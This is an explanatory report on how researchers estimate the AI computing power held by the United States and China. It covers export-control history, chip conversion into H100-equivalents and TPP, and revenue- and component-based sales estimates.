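# Estimating how much AI computing power the United States and China have

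## What is being counted, and why nobody has an exact figure

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to building and running AI systems, and the United States and China lead the world in AI development. Neither government publishes a verified count of the AI chips on its territory or held by its companies, so researchers estimate national totals from company accounts, customs records, export rules, smuggling cases and factory output. Their estimates differ, partly because the evidence is limited and partly because they do not all count the same thing.

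### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Prominent families include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The parts that matter most for counting are the processor die, which is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the die in the same package and feed it data. Some chips contain more than one processor die.

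Few companies can make either part. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains open databases on AI hardware. Huawei depends on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. The world's supply is easier to count because the accounts of a handful of firms cover most of it.

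In training, thousands of chips work together, often for weeks, to build a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model for users or other programs. The same chip can do both jobs, though not equally well, so a single national total doesn't show how well a country's chips suit each one. Training relies heavily on arithmetic power, while generating text often depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. Yet it is arguably better at inference than the H100, which also has far more arithmetic power, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

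Totals also need a date. The stock is all the computing power in place at a given moment, and the flow is what buyers add over a period. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch, puts the combined power of the leading designers' chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the power of a single Nvidia H100. The two numbers match by coincidence, since some of the chips are much weaker than an H100 and some are stronger. The flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its hardware research. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, about a tenth of that earlier total. An estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore badly out of date a year later, even if it was right. Adding up shipments also overstates how much computing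 power is running, because some chips fail and others sit in storage until there is electricity for them. ChinaTalk's count does not subtract chips that have burned out.

### What it means for a country to "have" a chip

Hosted compute is the chips inside a country's borders. Owned compute is the chips the country's companies own, wherever they are. Accessible compute is the chips its companies can use, including chips they rent.

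An American cloud company might own an Nvidia server in a Malaysian data centre and rent it to a Chinese firm. In a hosted count, the server is Malaysian and adds to neither the American nor the Chinese total. In an owned count, it is American. In an accessible count, it is Chinese, and it may also be American because the owner could rent it to an American customer when the contract ends. Accessible totals for different countries can therefore overlap, so they need not add up to the world's supply.

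| Type of count | The server adds to the total of |
|---|---|
| Hosted | Malaysia |
| Owned | United States |
| Accessible | China, and possibly the United States |

Published figures vary widely with the definition used. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts compute by where it is hosted, using customs records and data on domestic production, and reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by ownership, and reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70% of the world total at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The two American percentages are similar, but the first includes all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, and the second includes only those five companies' chips,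 in any country.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e, about 14% of the world total of 20 million, while Epoch estimates that China owns 5%, or roughly 1 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. ChinaTalk counts about 1 million H100e in data centres abroad and 450,000 H100e of smuggled chips, while Epoch leaves out both rented offshore compute and smuggled chips. Epoch also leaves out chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which account for some 200,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's figure. Without these three items, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.2 million, close to Epoch's.

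A count of the chips "inside China" depends on whether it includes Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. When the first Nvidia H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A count of mainland China alone would leave out the chips in Hong Kong.

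### The four channels

Chinese companies get computing power in four ways:

- legal imports of foreign chips;
- smuggled foreign chips;
- chips from domestic producers, of which Huawei is the largest;
- chips in data centres abroad, which Chinese companies use remotely, usually through a rental or cloud contract.

The first three channels add to the chips in China. The fourth adds only to the chips that Chinese companies can use or, if they bought the equipment themselves, own. Estimators have to separate the channels carefully to avoid counting some chips twice. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, for instance, covers only chips physically moved into China. It excludes cloud computing abroad, which US rules generally permitted when Epoch published the estimate in April 2026. ChinaTalk's remote-access figure includes both capacity that Chinese companies rent from others and whole clusters they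 built overseas for their own use.

The available evidence also varies widely by channel. ChinaTalk has the most confidence in its number for legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies whose filings include a good deal of information about sales to China. Chinese chipmakers' reports give a fair idea of how many units they ship, but there is more doubt about how well the chips perform. Evidence on smuggling comes largely from indictments and journalism, which cover an unknown fraction of the trade. Rental is the least documented, because the contracts are private and few of the parties have a reason to disclose them.

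### What the rules have allowed, and when

The date of sale, as well as the model, can determine whether a foreign chip in China was imported legally or smuggled. Nvidia could legally sell its A100, released in 2020, to China until October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls, which have changed direction more than once.

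- October 2022: BIS placed new controls on exports of advanced computing chips to China, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's alert, described at the time. Limits on arithmetic performance and network bandwidth barred the A100. Nvidia's A800 and H800, versions with slower networking, remained legal.
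- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits, which now barred the A800 and H800 too. The much weaker H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the new limits, was legal.
- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Five days later it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a regulatory filing by Nvidia (2025).
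- July 2025: The government reversed course and assured Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, as Fortune (2025) reported. It issued some in August, though Nvidia's next filing, which Capital Brief quoted, recorded no shipments under them so far.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to some sales of the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such exports to China, and it now reviews each application on its merits. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that American customers have received for use in the United States.
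- January to August 2026: China restricted purchases from its own side. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted a remark by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that China was "rejecting" the H200. In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers if they applied and gave their reasons, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported.
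- May 2026: In guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in China, even when the delivery address is in another country.
- November 2026: A rule in force from 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

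The Malaysian server shows the difference between the last two entries. The May guidance covered a Chinese firm that wanted to buy the server. The November rule also covers the American company that owns the server and rents it out, if the data centre serves Chinese customers on a large enough scale.

### Who makes the estimates, and what they can see

Epoch AI has the broadest coverage, with separate databases of chip sales, chip owners and chip imports. It draws on financial reports, company disclosures, capital spending, trade records and industry analysts' estimates, so its data cover money and goods crossing borders much better than they cover chip use. Epoch AI notes that its ownership data do not show who runs programs on the chips, and most developers of leading AI models do not own the chips they train on. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, follows the chip supply chain and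 data-centre construction closely, but it sells much of its detailed data to subscribers, which makes its numbers harder for outsiders to check.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has concentrated on smuggling. Its best-known estimate, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), is a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Grunewald and Fist thought there was a 90% chance that the true number was between about 17,500 and 780,000. The top of that range is about 45 times the bottom, even though the estimate covers only one channel in one year.

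ChinaTalk tried to cover all four channels at once, but some of the data it needed isn't public. It asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. ChinaTalk is confident that its total is correct within an order of magnitude but would be "shocked" if it proved much more accurate than that.

US officials have some data that outsiders lack. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter applying to sell H200s to China must report how many it has shipped in the United States and list the remote users in China who would have access to the exported chips. But licence files omit smuggled chips and Huawei's output. ChinaTalk's writer hoped that the government has a credible secret estimate. In public work, Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries using data on AI clusters from Epoch, a private research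 group. They described the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Chinese government bodies can ask domestic operators directly about their computing power, which no foreign researcher can do, but the public sees only a national total in operations per second. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Converting such a total into a number of chips requires knowing which machines it covers and what numerical precision it assumes, because a typical AI chip runs about twice as fast when the precision is halved.

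### The American total is an estimate too

American computing power is better documented than China's, but nobody has counted it either. The large cloud companies report what they spend on buildings and equipment, but not how many accelerators they operate. Epoch estimates each chip designer's worldwide sales, then divides the chips among owners using capital spending, disclosures, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres.

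Google's TPUs illustrate the resulting error. Google uses most of them in its own data centres, so many are never sold at a public price. Epoch estimates the company's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The width of that interval, 1.4 million H100e, is larger than the total Epoch attributes to Chinese owners.

Government systems are harder to count because military and intelligence agencies do not publish inventories of their accelerators. The chips they buy still enter the seller's revenue, so a world total includes them, but researchers cannot use public records to assign them to a government owner. When an agency rents capacity from a commercial cloud, an ownership count lists the chips under the cloud company and does not show who is using them.

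## Converting different chips to a common unit

Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s between early 2024 and April 2025, by ChinaTalk's count. Amazon reported in February 2026 that it had about 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips. The two fleets have almost the same number of chips, but a Trainium2 can do more than four times as much arithmetic per second as an H20. Amazon's fleet therefore comes to more than 900,000 H100e, and the Chinese one to about 224,000.

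An estimate of computing power can double depending on whether "chip" means a package or one of the processor dies inside it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put shipments of the company's Blackwell generation at 6 million GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI worked out from the small print on his slide that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Published performance ratings are for a whole package, so they need to be multiplied by 3 million.

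### The formula

Epoch and ChinaTalk both convert a fleet like this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" is the numerical precision: the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Manufacturers publish peak rates in trillions of operations per second, written as TOPS for whole numbers and teraflops (TFLOPS) for floating-point numbers, which can include fractions. The formula accepts either unit. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

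The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H20's is 296 trillion. Each H20 therefore counts as about 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e), and it takes between six and seven H20s to match one H100. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352 H20s converts to about 224,000 H100e.

A chip's peak rate is a theoretical maximum. It doesn't account for memory bandwidth, the links between chips, software quality or the share of the peak that real programs reach. For example, ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one H100e, even though the H800 has slower networking than the H100.

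### The measure in US export rules

US export rules use a closely related measure called total processing performance, or TPP (some analysts write "total processing power"). The Bureau of Industry and Security built its October 2023 chip limits around it. The legal definition, in the Federal Register (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. TPP is therefore the datasheet rate multiplied by the number of bits. The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the H20 has 296 × 8 = 2,368.

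Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits puts different precisions on one scale. In the rule's own example, a chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. For most AI chips, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives the same answer as the H100e formula.

The thresholds help explain which chips Nvidia could sell. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is just over the main limit of 4,800. The H20 is just under 2,400, where one of the rule's lower tiers begins. A further limit starts at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, so how far a chip exceeds "the threshold" depends on which limit the writer means. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost 10 times the threshold.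 That is right for the 1,600 limit, but they are only 3.3 times the 4,800 limit.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China at a TPP of 21,000, or about 1.3 H100e per chip. It added a separate limit on memory bandwidth, which TPP doesn't measure. Licence applicants also have to state the combined TPP of the chips they want to export, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. For 10,000 H200s, the combined TPP would be about 158 million, which converts to 10,000 H100e.

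The two measures give different results for Nvidia's B300. Most chips that support both 4-bit and 8-bit calculations run twice as fast at 4 bits, but the B300 runs three times as fast. In its fastest configuration, it has a TPP of 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. When a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the rules use the highest value, so the B300's official TPP is 60,000. That makes it worth 3.8 H100s, while the H100e formula makes it worth 2.5.

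The choice between 4-bit and 8-bit ratings already affects chip comparisons in the policy debate. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* described the B30A, a proposed export chip with half the power of a B300, as more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. That figure uses the 4-bit rating. At 8 bits, the B30A would be about eight times as powerful as the H20.

### Ratios for the main chips

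The table gives the value of one chip of each type. Most of the ratings come from Epoch. The 16-bit figures for Nvidia's B200 and B300 come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and doubling them gives the 8-bit rates. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same processor die as the H100, though its memory is larger and faster.

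| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500–5,000 | 36,000–40,000 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500–5,000 | 54,000–60,000 (at 4 bits) | 2.3–2.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 1,300 | about 10,400 | 0.66 |
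| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 4,480–6,400 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 12,000–12,800 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.51 |

Google's TPU has no row because it is a family of very different chips. Epoch's sales model covers six versions, and its median estimate of what Google pays per chip ranges from $2,300 for the oldest to $12,000 for the newest. Converting a number of TPUs into H100e requires estimating how many of each version Google bought.

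### Precision

Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic usually doesn't change a chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e). For example, the H100's rate halves to 989 trillion operations per second and the A100's halves to 312 trillion, so the A100 is still worth 0.32 H100e.

Moving to 4-bit arithmetic changes a great deal, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it and the previous generation, Hopper, does not. The Hopper chips include the H100, H200 and H20. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 940,000 B300s by October 2025. At the chip's higher rating, the same fleet converts as follows:

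| Precision | B300 rate | H100 rate | 940,000 B300s in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 989 | 2.4 million |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 1,979 | 2.4 million |
| 4-bit | 15,000 | 1,979 (its 8-bit rate, the fastest it has) | 7.1 million |

China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e in every row. With the same chips in both fleets, the B300 fleet is therefore about 11 times as powerful as the H20 fleet at 8 bits and about 32 times at 4 bits.

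The choice between 8-bit and 4-bit rates also changes national comparisons. IFP estimated that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips were counted at their 8-bit rate, and 49 times as much at their 4-bit rate. It preferred the 8-bit figure for most purposes. In December 2025 there was no evidence that leading developers trained large models in a way that benefited from 4-bit arithmetic. Hopper chips can also get part of the benefit of 4-bit formats when running a finished model, by storing its numbers in 4 bits and calculating in 8. IFP expected 4-bit use to grow, though, and as it does, an 8-bit total will increasingly understate what Blackwell chips can do.

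### Dense and sparse ratings

Many chips have two published ratings at the same precision. The dense rating is the chip's speed when it processes every number in a matrix, the grid of numbers on which AI models do most of their arithmetic. The sparse rating is its speed when many of those numbers are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them. Qualcomm (2025), a chip designer, calls dense performance the reliable and straightforward measure, and the US rules require it for TPP.

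Sparse figures are usually twice as high as dense ones and look better in marketing. Lockwood's technical notes on the B200 list 5,000 teraflops dense and 10,000 sparse at 8 bits. Dividing the sparse figure by the H100's dense 1,979 gives 5.1 H100e per B200, twice the correct value. Using sparse figures for both chips would give the right ratio as long as sparsity doubled both. It is easy to mix the two when a news report doesn't say which kind of rating it is quoting.

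### Power and cooling

Nvidia also rates the same model differently depending on how much power it can draw. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists 16-bit performance of 2,250 teraflops for the B200, but 2,500 in the GB200 system, where liquid cooling lets the chip run at higher power. Published 4-bit figures for the B300 differ by the same proportion, probably for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* reported 15,000 teraflops, while Epoch AI used 13,500 in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

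An 11% difference in rating adds up to a lot of computing power across a fleet as large as America's. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million B200s by October 2025, equal to 3.6 million H100e at the lower rating and 4 million at the higher one. The gap of about 400,000 H100e is nearly as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China. Epoch uses the higher rating because Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in the liquid-cooled systems.

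### The reference chip

Some estimates use a different reference chip. IFP counts in B300-equivalents, where one unit is the 8-bit computing rate of a B300. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China would be 1.1 to 1.2 million in that unit. The world total would shrink in proportion, so China's share would remain 14%. Changing the reference chip misleads only readers who compare figures in different units or miss that the author also changed the precision.

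### Disputed Ascend specifications

Huawei's chips are harder to convert because sources disagree about their speed. Sources most often rate the Ascend 910B at 320 teraflops at 16-bit precision, but Epoch found figures from 280 to 400 for its sub-variants, and Blablová and Rahman use 376. Some of that spread reflects real differences between versions, so the right average depends on how many of each Huawei made. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and converts them to about 202,000 H100e. The same chips would come to 170,000 H100e at the low end of Epoch's range and 243,000 at the high end.

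The 16-bit figures for the 910C are close together. Blablová and Rahman give 752, SemiAnalysis gives 780, and a commonly quoted figure of 800 may be rounded. Epoch found no published 8-bit rating, so in its sales database it assumes that the chip runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch instead divides the 910C's 16-bit rate by the H100's 16-bit rate.

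Both methods give roughly 0.8 H100e per chip because the H100's rate doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and the 910C's is assumed to double too. Their agreement is therefore no evidence for that assumption. If the 910C gained nothing from 8-bit arithmetic, it would be worth only 0.4 H100e in an 8-bit comparison, and ChinaTalk's 650,000 910Cs would be worth about 249,000 H100e instead of about 499,000. Doubling is still the more reasonable guess, since the 910B's published 8-bit ratings are twice its 16-bit ones.

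The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has a published 8-bit rating of 1,000 teraflops, which makes it worth 0.51 H100e, less than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei cut the silicon in each chip from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 consists of about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs, together equal to 880,000 H100e. Counting every chip as a 910C would raise the total to about 1.2 million H100e.

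Published figures also differ for chips from smaller Chinese makers, but this affects China's total less. Figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon, imply 0.26 to 0.35 H100e per chip. Cambricon sold only about 135,000 of them in 2024 and 2025, so the difference changes China's total by about 12,000 H100e.

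## Counting chips sold worldwide from revenue and supply data

Chip designers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the public database behind ChinaTalk's world total, estimates the missing numbers for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Where a company sells its chips to outside customers, the basic calculation is:

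number of chips = revenue from that chip ÷ average price

For most chips neither the revenue nor the price is public, so Epoch has to estimate both. How it does that depends on what each company discloses. (Its Huawei figures combine outside analysts' estimates of production.)

### Nvidia

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into "compute" and "networking" (the cables and switches that connect chips). Epoch AI starts from the compute figure, $102.3 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2025, and assumes that 1% to 5% of it comes from software and cloud services.

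The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives describe the mix when they present results. For example, they said Blackwell chips made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025.

Prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Jensen Huang. He said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 or 4.2 million at $30,000. Rounding probably explains part of the gap. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. Epoch settled on an average of about $28,000 per chip for 2024, falling to just under $26,000 in 2025.

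Here is the calculation for July to September 2025, using the chip counts and reference prices in Epoch AI's quarterly data. Nvidia doesn't report revenue by chip, so the revenue column is the chip count multiplied by the reference price.

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
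| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| Total | $39.3 billion | | 1,015,000 | | 2,371,000 |

The table leaves out about 17,000 H20s, which would add less than 3,000 H100e. The revenue total is plausible because Nvidia reported $111 billion of compute revenue for the nine months to October 2025, an average of $37 billion a quarter, and its sales were rising.

### What a 20% error does

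A mistake about price matters more than a mistake about which Blackwell or Hopper chips Nvidia sold.

| If in fact... | Nvidia's total for the quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| every price was 20% higher | 1.98 million H100e | −17% |
| every price was 20% lower | 2.96 million H100e | +25% |
| only the B300's price was 20% higher | 2.14 million H100e | −10% |
| a fifth of the B300 revenue came from B200s | 2.41 million H100e | +2% |
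| a fifth of the B300 revenue came from H100s and H200s | 2.28 million H100e | −4% |

Because the calculation divides revenue by price, setting a price too low raises the estimate more than setting it too high by the same amount lowers it. Errors in how revenue is split among chips partly cancel out, because overcounting one chip means undercounting another. They don't cancel fully because a million dollars buys 59 H100e as B300s, 68 as B200s and 40 as H100s.

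The H20 is the exception, at about 12 H100e per million dollars. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 362,000 of them in the first quarter of 2025, equal to 54,000 H100e. If that estimate were 20% too high, Nvidia's worldwide total for the quarter would be off by less than 1%, but the estimate of China's legal imports would be 20% too high.

Huang's remarks in late 2025 also provide a check on the totals. Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, while Huang reported 4 million and 3 million. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from Epoch's estimate would equal about 1.2 million H100e. Subtracting the 300,000 extra Hoppers leaves a possible undercount of almost 900,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch attributes to all Chinese owners. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high, but it has not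 resolved the difference.

### AMD

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so the Instinct share has to be estimated first. AMD's most useful disclosure is that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch could only narrow Instinct's share to between 25% and 40% of the combined $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Prices add more uncertainty, because they range from about $10,000 for an MI300X bought in bulk to $30,000 for an MI355X. AMD's share of the market is small enough that these errors hardly affect the world total.

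### Google

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that completes the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Broadcom's accounts therefore contain Google's spending, mixed with other business. Epoch separates it like this for Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year:

1. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI semiconductors.
2. Its executives said that custom AI chips were about 65% of that, or $13 billion. The rest was networking.
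3. Google accounted for about 90% of the custom chips, or roughly $12 billion.

The 90% is an estimate. Epoch had better evidence for 2024. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose what it paid Broadcom, which was about $987 million. Subtracting that left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

TPUs had no public selling price, so Epoch builds one from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit margin:

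price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make. At a 60% margin, which Epoch thinks most likely, Google would pay $4,375. At 50%, the bottom of Epoch's range, it would pay $3,500, and the same spending would buy 25% more chips.

The mix of TPU versions changes the number of chips far more than the margin does. If all $12 billion had gone on v6e chips at Epoch's median price of $4,100, Google would have received 2.9 million chips. The same money would have bought only 1 million of the newer v7, at $12,000 each. The two fleets are much closer in computing power, at 2.7 million and 2.3 million H100e, because a v7 is about two and a half times as powerful as a v6e. One research firm put the v7's price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money, though two other reports are close to Epoch's figure.

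### Amazon

Amazon doesn't report revenue for its Trainium chips separately, so Epoch first tried to estimate how many were in Amazon's data centers. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million Trainium2s. Amazon had built both for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The three researchers judged that these sites held about half of all Trainium2s, so they estimated the total at 2 million to 3 million, with 2.5 million as the best guess.

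In February 2026, Amazon published a figure of 1.4 million chips, which was below Epoch AI's range. Epoch's best guess had been 1.8 times as high, an excess of 1.1 million chips, equivalent to over 700,000 H100e. Epoch now uses Amazon's figure and has cut its estimate for the two campuses to about 1 million chips at the end of 2025. That is around 70% of the fleet, so the larger mistake was assuming that the campuses held half of it.

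Evidence from the supply chain had suggested a lower number. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity reserved at TSMC to forecast production of 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch knew about the forecast but thought it was too low.

### Checking sales against components

Every advanced AI chip uses up parts that the industry can make only in limited quantities. Epoch AI multiplies its chip counts by the parts in each chip and compares the result with world supply. It tracks three of them: wafers, the discs of silicon from which TSMC cuts processor dies; HBM; and CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins dies and memory into one package. The formulas are:

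- processor wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work), where "dies" means complete sets if a chip has more than one;
- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work);
- HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that work.

The 541,000 B300s in the Nvidia example carry 288 gigabytes of HBM each. At $15 a gigabyte, that comes to about $2.3 billion before any losses in packaging, or a quarter of world spending on HBM in those three months. But most of the memory would have gone into packages in the previous quarter. Epoch assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before a sale and that TSMC finishes the processor wafers about ten weeks before, so it counts the memory and wafers as used that much earlier.

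The supply figures come from other sources. Epoch estimates the number of advanced wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from them by their price. It takes packaging capacity from industry reports and the size of the HBM market from memory makers and analysts. For 2025, it estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM, 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 10% of advanced wafers. Wafer supply is a weak check on the chip count because phones and other products use most advanced wafers.

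Memory gives the tightest limit. Nvidia alone used 69% of the HBM, so if it had made 20% more chips than Epoch estimates, with the same mix of models, the four companies would have needed about 104% of that year's HBM production. Epoch is therefore unlikely to have undercounted Nvidia's output by much. A large undercount is still possible because the size of the HBM market and the price per gigabyte are also estimates.

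Outside estimates of packaging mostly agree with Epoch's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers of CoWoS packaging in 2024, while Epoch estimated 187,000. Their estimates for Google in 2025 differ more, at 96,000 wafers from JP Morgan and 81,000 from Epoch. JP Morgan's figure includes everything made for Broadcom, which may include chips for Meta.

Counting components also picks up chips that a company made but didn't sell. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock, which Epoch converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held another 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese buyers. Those H200s, equal to 700,000 H100e, didn't yet appear in sales figures.

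In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM went somewhere other than the four American designers. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US controls on it took effect. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone.

### The world total and its growth

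Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gave an initial total of more than 15 million H100e, but its data covered Nvidia's sales only to late October 2025. Including the rest of the year brings the total at the end of 2025 to about 20 million, more than half of which was sold that year.

The makers' shares of new computing power in the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a ranking that uses the same H100e measure:

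| Designer | H100e shipped, October to December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Google, AMD and Amazon together supplied almost a third of the total. Counting only Nvidia chips would miss this share, and would understate US computing power more than China's, because Nvidia sells to customers around the world while Google and Amazon have kept most of their chips for their own data centres. Google's TPUs alone provide almost 4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power that Chinese companies can use. Assigning TPUs to an owner will become harder now that Google and Broadcom have agreed to sell some directly to Anthropic and other companies.

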